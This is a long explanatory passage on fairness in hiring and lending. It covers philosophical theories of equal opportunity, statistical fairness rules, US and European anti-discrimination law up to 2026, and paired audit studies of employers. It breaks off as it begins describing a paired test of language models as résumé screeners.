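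To compare people who grew up in different circumstances, the economist John Roemer proposed sorting them into types, such as children of rich parents and children of poor parents, and measuring each person's effort by their rank within their own type. He reasons that a type's general level of effort results from its circumstances, so no member should gain or lose because of it.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, give an example in which years of education represent effort and sex is the circumstance. Two women have five and three years of education, and two men have seven and five. On their reading of Rawls, the woman and the man with five years should have the same job prospects. On Roemer's view, the woman with five years should have the same prospects as the man with seven, because each ranks first among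 their own sex. The man with five years may then end up with a worse job than the woman with five.

Roemer's view leads to demographic parity when applied to a single round of selection, as does any other method that compares candidates by their rank within their own group.

### Do the formal rules express these theories?

Heidari and colleagues argue that several statistical rules are special cases of these theories. They define a person's advantage from a decision as

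u = a − d,

where a is what the person gets and d is what they deserve, given the things for which they are responsible. Opportunities are equal if people who deserve the same have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their circumstances. Different choices of a and d produce different rules:

| Rule | What a person gets (a) | What a person deserves (d) | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection | The same for everyone | Rawls |
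| Equalized odds | Selection | Selection if qualified | Rawls |
| Equal predictive value | The actual outcome | The predicted outcome | Roemer |

Equal predictive value means that precision is the same in every group, and so is the share of rejected candidates who are unqualified.

For equalized odds, a qualified person deserves 1, so their advantage is 0 if the selector accepts them and −1 if not. Giving qualified people in both groups the same prospects therefore means equal true positive rates. The same reasoning for unqualified people, who deserve 0, gives equal false positive rates.

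The link between equalized odds and Rawls is weaker than the algebra. Heidari and colleagues' version of Rawls requires that what people deserve not depend on their circumstances. In Williams's warrior society, being qualified depends heavily on circumstances, so the competition violates Rawls's principle even though it satisfies equalized odds. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have affected the outcomes. Equalized odds expresses Rawls's idea only where people already had fair chances to qualify, and in Williams's example they did not. Demographic parity fits Rawls no better, since Rawls lets talent and willingness affect who gets a position.

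The proof linking Roemer to equal predictive value has a different flaw. It treats "predicted to succeed" and "predicted to fail" as the only two ranks, but the same prediction can correspond to different ranks in different groups. In the invented applicant pool, the common threshold selects the top 50% of group A and the top 20% of group B. An applicant at the 70th percentile of group A therefore gets a place, while one at the 70th percentile of group B does not. Roemer would count these two as equals, but equal predictive value compares selected people only with other selected people. It preserves Roemer's comparison by rank within groups only if the groups' selection rates match.

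The mapping still helps expose the assumption about what people deserve that underlies each rule. Equal predictive value, for instance, rests on the assumption that people deserve to be treated according to their risk. That is plausible for drunk drivers, whom the law punishes alike although only some of them crash. Heidari and colleagues add that at most one such assumption usually fits a given case, so there is often no moral reason to want two conflicting rules at once.

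### Unequal preparation or a wrong record?

Suppose an employer records 62% of applicants from group A and 38% of applicants from group B as qualified. Worse schools may have left a smaller proportion of group B able to do the job. Or the same proportion of each group may be able to do it, and the records are wrong. Both explanations may be partly true, but they call for different remedies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a university choosing mathematics students by their school grades. If expensive schools raise grades without making students better at mathematics, the university can use a more accurate test. It will then admit more students from poor families and select more accurately on merit. But if expensive schools teach more mathematics, a better test will still show a gap, and the university can admit more poor students only by passing over some who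 are better prepared.

A wrong record is therefore a failure to apply the principle, and unequal preparation is an objection to the principle itself.

### Biased outcomes

Statistical tests of fairness usually take recorded outcomes as the truth. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) distinguishes the recorded outcome, Y, from the true one, Y′. The two differ, for example, when the police arrest members of one group more often than members of another for the same crime.

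Suppose a manager recognizes every good worker from group A but records a quarter of the good workers from group B as failures. Candidates from group B who have a 0.9 chance of doing well will then have only a 0.675 chance of a good record. A score trained on these records is calibrated to the manager's opinion, so an employer who hires everyone scoring above 0.7 will reject these candidates while hiring people from group A who are no better.

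Equal opportunity sometimes survives this kind of error. If the manager's mistakes are random, the good workers with good records are a fair sample of all the group's good workers, and the true positive rate in the records is about right. It is wrong if the manager and the selection rule undervalue the same people. Suppose an employer tries out a screening tool on its present staff, who include 100 good workers from each group:

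| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 100 | 100 |
| Good workers the tool would accept | 80 | 60 |
| Good workers the manager recognizes | 100 | 75 |
| True positive rate in the records | 80% | 80% |
| Real true positive rate | 80% | 60% |

In this example, the employer's audit would show perfect equality even though the tool would reject all 25 people the manager misjudges, perhaps because the tool and the manager both rate the same style of speaking highly.

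### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even an honest record covers only the people whom the selector accepted. Researchers call outcomes that are visible only for selected people selective labels.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that if a selector measures equal opportunity only among the people it accepted, the gap between groups is always zero, because everyone in that sample got in. Under the common threshold in the applicant pool, the selector sees only the qualified people it accepted, 450 in group A and 180 in group B. The measured acceptance rate for qualified people is therefore 100% in both groups, while the real rates are 72.6% and 47.4%.

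Selectors often fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this can hide the gap too. In group B, the selector rejected 800 people, of whom 200 were qualified. Suppose the model is right about group A but estimates that only 68 of those 800 were qualified. The selector will then calculate group B's true positive rate as 180/(180 + 68), or 72.6%, exactly the same as group A's. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general formula:

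measured rate = real rate × (1 − rε/q),

where r is the share of the group that the selector rejects, ε is how much the model overestimates the share of those people who are qualified, and q is the share of the whole group that counts as qualified once the gaps are filled. Here ε is negative, so the measured rate is too high. A selector who adjusts its decisions until the measured gap closes may only be exploiting the model's mistakes.

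To limit this danger, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the model's errors on rejected people from accepted people who resemble them. This works only if the selector has accepted such people before. A selector who has always used the common threshold in the applicant pool, for example, has never accepted anybody who scores 0.5, and so has no outcomes to learn from for people with that score. Their algorithm therefore encourages the selector to try accepting a wider range of candidates. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as an algorithm that could see every outcome.

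### What do the scores say about ability?

If neither scores nor outcomes can settle how able two groups are, the selector has to assume something. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a selector cares about, such as perseverance, from the measurements it has, such as answers to a survey about perseverance. They describe two assumptions about how these are related:

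- "What you see is what you get": the measurements reflect the real qualities closely.
- "We're all equal": the groups have about the same real qualities, whatever the measurements suggest.

Each assumption supports a different rule. If the measurements are accurate, it is fair to treat people with similar measurements similarly, and forcing the groups' results to match is unfair to better candidates. But if the groups are equal and the measurements are biased, relying on the measurements causes discrimination that matching the groups' results would avoid. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, worked differently for African American students. Admissions offices can reasonably choose different rules depending on whether they trust the scores.

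"We're all equal" can mean that the groups really are equally able, or that selectors should treat them as if they were, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as a bad neighborhood school. The mathematics of demographic parity is the same on both readings, but its effect on the number of qualified people selected is different. If the groups are unequally prepared and the scores are right, parity selects 570 qualified people from the applicant pool, 60 fewer than the 630 selected under the common threshold. If group B's scores are too low, and its candidates, taken in order, are really as good as group A's, then the top 350 people in each group all have a 0.9 chance of success. Parity then selects 630 qualified people, so the selector loses nothing by using it.

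Each assumption may be only partly true. As Friedler and colleagues acknowledge, a biased test can exaggerate a real difference, and then both rules correct by the wrong amount. Equal opportunity falls between the two assumptions, because it allows for a score that works badly for one group but accepts the recorded outcomes as they are.

### When does a fairness rule help the disadvantaged group?

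A selector who wants to make up for unequal preparation also needs to know how selection affects the people selected. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a lender whose decisions change borrowers' credit scores. Borrowers who repay gain points, those who default lose points, and people who are refused keep the same score.

Take the earlier example of a lender that accepts only people with at least a 0.8 chance of repaying. Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 100. A borrower then gains on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. Group A has far more customers than group B, so the lender keeps its most profitable rule for group A and adjusts group B to match. If the chances of repaying are spread as in the applicant pool, the results for every 1,000 members of group B are:

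| Rule | Loans to group B | Average change in group B's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold | 200 | +7.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 392 | +2.2 |
| Demographic parity | 500 | −0.5 |

The extra loans go to people with a 0.5 chance of repaying, who lose 25 points on average. Both fairness rules leave group B worse off than the profit-seeking lender would, and parity lowers the group's average score below where it started.

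The result reverses if those people have a 0.75 chance of repaying instead. The lender would still refuse them, but each would gain 12.5 points on average from a loan, so either rule would help. Fairness rules are useful when a loan is too risky for the lender but still good for the borrower. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and parity can each improve, preserve or worsen a group's average score, and that neither is always better for the group. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This may happen if the group is so sharply divided between high and low scorers that nearly all its good borrowers already score high, which gives it the higher true positive rate.

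These results depend on assumptions that favor the profit-seeking lender. Liu and colleagues assume that a loan has to be safer to attract the lender than to benefit the borrower, which guarantees that the most profitable threshold never lowers a group's average score. They model only one round of lending and assume that being refused does no direct harm. They also show that if the lender underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, and the fairness rules help in more cases. So the case for these rules is stronger when a group's scores are underestimated than when its members are badly prepared.

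### Admissions followed by hiring

A fair decision at one stage can lead to unequal treatment at the next. In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (2018), Kannan, Roth and Ziani model a college that admits students by an exam and an employer that hires some of its graduates. The exam and the college's grades are noisy but unbiased, and the employer uses everything it knows, including group membership, to estimate each graduate's ability.

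Suppose two groups have average abilities of 100 and 90, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, and the exam's error also has a standard deviation of 10. The college admits everyone who scores at least 100. Equally able people have the same chance of admission, but the admitted students' average ability is 105.6 in one group and 99.2 in the other, because a larger share of the lower group's admitted students got in by luck. By the same logic as Kelley's formula, the employer will demand better grades from the lower group. Two equally able students from different groups can therefore both get into the college and still have different chances of a job.

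The college can prevent this by being very selective and hiding its grades, as several top business schools do. If it raises the cutoff to 110, the averages become 109.2 and 103.2, so an employer that needs an expected ability of 102 will hire every graduate of both groups. A perfectly accurate exam would also solve the problem. Kannan and colleagues prove that when the exam is imperfect, the college reports informative grades, and employers have different requirements, no admissions cutoffs can make employers ignore group membership or give equally able people in both groups the same chance of ending up with a job.

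In this model, college only certifies ability, and employers don't care about fairness or diversity. The proof also takes the groups' unequal preparation as given. Its standard is stricter than equal true positive rates because it requires the groups to have equal chances at every level of ability. Even so, a selector that cares about what happens to its candidates cannot judge its rule in isolation.

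### Inequality between identical groups

Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, ask whether selection on merit can by itself produce unequal preparation. They start with two identical groups, whose members are either "high" or "low" in merit. In each generation, a college fills all its places, admitting high types before low types and giving people of the same type the same chance in both groups. Selection is therefore always meritocratic and satisfies equalized odds. People who attend college very probably end up as high types, and the next generation inherits the result.

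If the college has places for 30% of the population and 90% of its students end up high, then 27% of each group is high in the long run. Chance still creates gaps that can last for generations, especially when small groups compete for few places, but on average the gaps close.

A small change to the model makes them permanent. Suppose that people who miss out on college are slightly more likely to become high types anyway if their group has more high types than the other, for example because they have contacts who help them find work. If this adds three percentage points to their chances, the model's equations show the groups settling at about 35% and 20% high types. If it adds 15 points or more, the group that fell behind eventually has no high types. Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a continuous range of ability.

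The permanent gap depends on the assumption that people benefit from their group's success even when they aren't selected themselves. That is realistic where people find jobs through friends and relatives. Williams's society began with an injustice, but here the groups begin as equals. Every selection satisfies the principle, yet one group still ends up with most of the qualified people.

### Should selectors correct for earlier unfairness?

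One reply to Williams is that the society should feed its poor children and keep choosing the strongest warriors. Lowering the standard of strength would not feed the children, and it would leave everyone who depends on the army less protected. It would also take places from strong applicants who did not cause the hunger. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since a loan to somebody who cannot repay it adds a default to any disadvantages they already had.

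Correcting injustice earlier is difficult because the earlier stage is usually another selection. Schools prepare people for universities, and universities prepare them for jobs, so each selector can pass the responsibility back to the one before. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls a stage that controls access to many later opportunities a bottleneck, and recommends creating more routes around it. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, there is no earlier stage to correct, because each generation's selection produces the next generation's qualifications.

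Early correction is also never complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends Williams's story to a society that feeds all its children and teaches them all to use a sword, but where wealthy parents then hire private tutors. Rawls conceded that fair opportunity can be achieved only imperfectly as long as families exist. If selectors wait until everyone has had a fair start, people who did not have one will remain at a disadvantage.

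The weight of the reply depends on the purpose of the selection. It is strongest when people must perform at once and others will suffer if they fail, as with surgeons or soldiers about to fight. It is much weaker for schools, universities and apprenticeships, which exist to make people qualified. If a warrior academy feeds and trains its recruits for years, a thin child who would become a good warrior there is already qualified, in the sense that she would succeed if selected. If the academy rejects her for being weak today, it is judging her current strength instead of her ability to succeed there, and she has a complaint under the principle itself.

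## What does the law require when candidates are compared?

American law doesn't generally require employers to treat equally qualified candidates equally. An employer may hire a friend over a stranger with the same test score. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans only choices based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Guion's definition of unfair discrimination is broader, because it covers any two people who are equally likely to succeed.

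An employer can violate Title VII in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but rejects a larger share of one group than of another without sufficient justification. European lawyers similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Judges there have also ruled on when an employer may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man.

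### Disparate treatment

Under the ban on disparate treatment, a candidate's group must not change the employer's decision. This is similar to requiring a common threshold, but an employer who applies one threshold to estimates from Kelley's formula still breaks the law, because the formula uses Ben's group to give him a lower estimate than Anna for the same test score.

An employer cannot justify treating members of a group differently by showing that its generalization about the group is accurate. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the Los Angeles water and power department, which made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalization was true, but many individual women would not outlive the average man, and the Court held that Title VII protects individuals.

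Courts also consider motive, which no formal rule can take into account. If an employer scores applicants by neighborhood to keep out Black applicants, as the lender did in the earlier example, that motive makes the scoring disparate treatment.

An employer also cannot choose staff to suit the racial preferences of customers or coworkers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the US government on the law, describes this as intentional discrimination. The restaurant owner with racist customers therefore cannot rate a minority waiter lower for bringing back fewer diners. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that truly require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

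### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require passing scores on two standardized tests, in addition to a high school diploma, for the better-paid departments. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees who had joined those departments without a diploma continued to do their jobs well.

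The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement had a significant connection to job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
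3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies use a rule of thumb for the first step, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group rate. Researchers have also used the rule to check a hiring vendor's recommendations.

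In the invented applicant pool, the rule gives these results:

| How the selector fills the places | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | B's rate divided by A's | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 50.0% | 20.0% | 0.40 | No |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 29.1% | 0.71 | No |
| Just enough places for B to pass | 38.8% | 31.2% | 0.80 | Yes |
| Demographic parity | 35.0% | 35.0% | 1.00 | Yes |

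The four-fifths rule is a relaxed form of demographic parity. It compares selection rates regardless of who is qualified, and allows the lower rate to be up to a fifth below the higher one. An employer who gave the qualified members of both groups the same chance would fail it. To pass, the selector has to give group B 312 places, and qualified members of group B then have a 62% chance of selection, compared with 56% in group A.

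The rule can mislead when the number of applicants is very small or very large. If ten men and ten women apply and an employer hires five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to the passing mark of 0.8. If 10,000 of each apply and the employer hires 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio passes at 0.84, though chance would almost never produce a gap of 800 hires. The guidelines therefore also allow agencies to consider statistical significance.

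Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't settle a case. In the pool, the selector who uses a common threshold fails with a ratio of 0.40, well below 0.80, but can defend the scores as job-related because 90% of the people who score 0.9 would succeed. After the second step, the law's test looks more like a common threshold applied to a score that predicts performance.

Acceptable final selection rates don't settle a case either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defense to a claim about the test, because the Black candidates who failed it had their own claims as individuals. Demographic parity, by contrast, compares only the final rates.

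The third step gives employers a reason to use better evidence. In the pool, a detailed score identifies more qualified people than a score based on neighborhood alone, and gives group B 200 places instead of none. If the detailed score cost no more, an employer who refused to adopt it would lose the case. Equal opportunity could not be the alternative practice in this pool because it identifies fewer qualified people than the common threshold. There is also a separate legal obstacle to using it in employment tests.

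### The ban on group-specific cutoffs

From 1981, the US Employment Service encouraged state job centers to report aptitude scores as percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed this practice, known as race norming, in 1989. The test's correlation with job performance was only about 0.3, so it screened out many people who would have done well, and it screened out capable Black and Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than other capable applicants. The committee recommended continuing to adjust the scores, for essentially the same reason Cole gave in arguing for equal opportunity.

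Congress rejected the recommendation. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot set a separate threshold for each group, which is the standard method of achieving equal opportunity. They also cannot adjust scores with Kelley's formula or use Einhorn and Bass's procedure, which sets each group's cutoff at the score that predicts the same chance of success. If a test predicts differently for men and women, the employer cannot adjust scores or cutoffs by sex, even to treat equally promising people alike.

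Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. The FBI once required 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, and Jay Bauer, who did 29, sued. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women if each standard is equally hard for the sex it applies to. An employer that does this compares people by their standing within their own group, which Congress had stopped the job centers from doing.

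An employer can still narrow the gap without considering group membership by lowering the cutoff for everyone. If the selector drew lots for the pool's 700 places among all 1,300 candidates who score 0.5 or more, the true positive rates would be 52.1% in group A and 46.8% in group B, which would close most of the gap. But the selector would choose only about 501 qualified people, 93 fewer than under equal opportunity. The employer's motive may also still matter in court.

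### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion in 2003. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

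The Office of Legal Counsel built its opinion of June 9, 2026, on this dilemma. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they threaten employers with liability for unequal results alone, which pushes employers to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way to "smoke out" practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It therefore proposed three limits:

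- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.
- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap.
- Any alternative that the applicant proposes must work equally well, taking cost and other burdens into account.

The last limit would protect many employers who use coarse scores. An employer who sorted applicants by neighborhood could argue that a more detailed score was too expensive, no matter how many qualified people in group B it would have identified.

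The opinion also rejects the guidelines' requirements for validation, the studies employers use to prove that a test measures what a job requires. Under the guidelines, an employer who shows that scores predict performance must document 34 "essential" items, which the office considers far more than the statute requires. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Court struck down an aptitude test and a diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

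The office has a good argument about incentives, because the easiest way to reach a ratio of 0.80 in the applicant pool is to move 112 places from group A to group B on the basis of group membership, which is illegal. Its reading of the statute is less convincing. Congress required "business necessity", and a practice can be rational or helpful without being necessary. And if disparate impact covers only probable intentional discrimination, it adds little to the ban on disparate treatment, even though Congress made it a separate claim. The office replies that courts should read an ambiguous statute in a way that keeps it constitutional, and that the provision might be unconstitutional without these limits.

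Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, defends the older approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law judges an AI résumé screener as it judges any other test, by whether it measures what the job requires. Such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Her argument fits the principle about equally qualified candidates well, since a screen that doesn't measure qualifications will accept some equally qualified people and reject others. The office would answer that only a screen with no plausible connection to the job should create liability.

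### What other agencies did

The opinion followed an April 2025 executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", in which President Trump told agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever possible. The Education Department also acted, rescinding its disparate impact rule in July 2026. It will now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the school intended to discriminate (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

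On August 7 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had brought disparate-impact claims against car dealers, announced that it would no longer pursue them "in any context". Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule among several "suspect" statistical methods. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

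The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In early July it formally withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

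The commission also planned to issue a final rule in November, effective January 2027, withdrawing its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. The plan was under White House review by October, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes. The commission does not appear to have published the rule by early December. The withdrawal would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines, but OPM, the government's personnel office, has already removed references to them from its hiring regulations.

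Employers must keep their records for now. On June 24, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements until June 2029, as the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reported. The EEOC wants to repeal these requirements too, but must first invite public comments.

### What survives

None of this changes Title VII. The opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Applicants can still sue, but with less help from the government. The statute also still bans group-specific cutoffs.

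Withdrawing the guidelines may even make it harder for employers to defend themselves. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that the guidelines gave employers an officially approved way to prove that a test was job-related. Employers can still be held liable without them. Courts may still apply the same validation standards, so the firm advises employers to keep their studies.

These changes do not affect state and local laws. Ogletree Deakins notes that a growing number of jurisdictions apply their own disparate impact standards or require bias audits of automated hiring tools. For example, New York City's 2021 law requires employers who use such tools to publish the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, but it does not set a minimum ratio.

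The Supreme Court may change the law further. It has agreed to consider the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could affect employment cases.

In 1987 the Court allowed a California county to promote Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. The county had a voluntary affirmative action plan, and no woman held any of its 238 skilled craft jobs. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines does not reverse this decision, but the Office of Legal Counsel doubts that the decision's reasoning is still good law.

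### When a man and a woman are equally qualified

In 1995 the European Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over a job in the parks department of Bremen, Germany, for which Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann were equally qualified. Bremen's law automatically gave the job to the woman if women held fewer than half the posts at that grade. The court held that this "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunities and violated the European directive on equal treatment.

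Two years later, Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, challenged a similar law in North Rhine-Westphalia. It also preferred women in a tie, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favor. The court accepted this law, provided that the employer assessed every candidate individually and used no criteria that discriminated against women.

In *Marschall*, the court observed that managers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because they expect women to interrupt their careers or be less flexible in their working hours. That two candidates are equally qualified therefore "does not mean that they have the same chances". On this view, a preference for the woman offsets an advantage the man already had. The argument is strong where managers do favor men, but a tie-break cannot be adjusted to the size of that bias, so it may correct too much or too little.

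A tie-break would change nothing in the applicant pool with 700 places, because they go to exactly the 700 candidates who score 0.9. With 800 places, the last 100 go to some of the 600 candidates who score 0.5, half of them from each group:

| How the selector breaks ties | Places for A | Places for B | Qualified people selected | True positive rate: A | True positive rate: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
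| By lot | 550 | 250 | 680 | 76.6% | 53.9% |
| Always in favor of B | 500 | 300 | 680 | 72.6% | 60.5% |

The preference moves the groups closer to equal opportunity without reducing the number of qualified people selected. But equally promising candidates no longer have equal chances. At a score of 0.5, a group B candidate has a one in three chance of a place, and a group A candidate has none. *Kalanke* prohibits an automatic rule like this, while *Marschall* would require the selector to consider whether anything about a particular group A candidate should outweigh the preference.

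In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the European Court of Justice allowed preferences for the underrepresented sex only between candidates whose merits are equal or "substantially" equal. It rejected as disproportionate a Swedish regulation that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better qualified one, unless the difference was so great that the appointment would not be objective. Under this regulation, the University of Gothenburg had given a professorship to Elisabet Fogelqvist, although its selection board had ranked Leif Anderson higher.

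European law therefore leaves little room for equal opportunity as a formal rule. To achieve it in the 700-place pool, the selector must choose about 91 people from group B who score 0.5 over people from group A who score 0.9, and no court would call those scores substantially equal.

The European Union now requires a preference in some cases. A 2022 directive set a target for large listed companies to fill 40% of non-executive director posts, or 33% of all director posts, with members of the underrepresented sex by June 30, 2026. A company that misses its target must prefer a candidate of that sex over an equally qualified rival, unless weightier reasons favor the rival.

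### The British tie-break

In Great Britain, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 permits a similar preference but does not require it. An employer may favor a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer may not have a general policy of favoring the group. The section covers race, disability and other protected characteristics as well as sex.

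It is hard to decide which candidates are equally qualified. Cheshire Police treated 127 applicants who had passed its interview as equally qualified, and then favored those from underrepresented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man whom the force had rejected, took the force to an employment tribunal. In 2019 the tribunal found that the 127 were not equally qualified and that the force had discriminated against him.

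A tie-break can affect more places when the selector treats more candidates as equal. If the selector in the 700-place pool declared everyone with a score of 0.5 or more equally qualified and always preferred group B, it would accept all 500 such people from group B and only 200 of the 800 from group A. Group B would then get far more places than under demographic parity, even though the rule is meant to apply only to ties.

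## How can unequal treatment of equally qualified candidates be detected?

Rejected applicants seldom know who got the job, and almost never know how their record compared with that person's. Researchers who rely on surveys also lack information about applicants that employers have, as Bertrand and Mullainathan point out in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look quite different to the person hiring. An employer accused of unequal treatment can always reply that the candidate it preferred was better.

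One way to detect unequal treatment is a paired test, in which researchers send applications from invented candidates and compare the responses. The applications differ only in something that signals the candidate's group, usually the name. Because the researchers wrote the applications, they know that the qualifications on paper are equal.

### Invented applicants

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales and office jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one of each kind to carry a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and gave the others distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They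 dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognize them as distinctively Black names, although the records showed that they were.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. The gap was wider among applicants with stronger résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

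A single employer's response proves little about whether that employer discriminates. About 8% of the employers favored the White-sounding names and 3% favored the Black-sounding ones, but an employer who wants one interview and picks at random among four good résumés will always seem to favor one group. To judge a particular company, researchers have to test it many times.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters tested for unequal treatment by sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They aimed to send eight applications for each of 125 entry-level jobs per company, with each job in a different county. Companies contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after small adjustments.

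The gap varied a lot between companies. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a standard by which they would expect only about one of those 23 conclusions to be wrong.

### What a paired test can miss

Employers who respond differently to names might be reacting to social class, because names vary with parents' income and education as well as with race. If so, names that are more common in poorer families should get fewer callbacks than other names of the same race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues found no clear differences in callback rates between first names of the same race and sex. Both findings count against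 the class explanation, although employers might still associate every distinctively Black name with poverty.

Paired tests also don't show why a name mattered. The responses would look the same whether an employer disliked Black applicants or believed that they were less productive on average and marked them down accordingly, as Kelley's formula would.

The result also depends on how strong the invented applications are. In the earlier example, two groups have the same average ability, but the test is noisier for one of them. An employer who requires an estimated ability of 115 accepts a score of 118.75 from the group with the precise test but requires 130 from the other. If two applicants, one from each group, both score 120, the employer hires only the one from the group with the precise test. The employer would reject both applicants if they scored 110 and hire both if they scored 135,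 so a researcher who used only those pairs would find no difference. If the employer required only 85, the cutoffs would be 81.25 and 70, and a pair scoring 75 would show a gap in the opposite direction. Kline and colleagues warn that these experiments can miss bias against applicants who are more or less qualified than the invented ones, as well as bias at later stages of hiring.

A paired test also cannot detect a bad criterion that an employer or lender applies to everyone. The lender who scores applicants by neighborhood would treat two applications from the same street identically, whatever the names on them, and still refuse most good borrowers in group B.

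### Language models as résumé screeners

Researchers can run paired tests on language models much more cheaply than on employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real entry-level job postings. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each posting, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving the candidate a phone interview.

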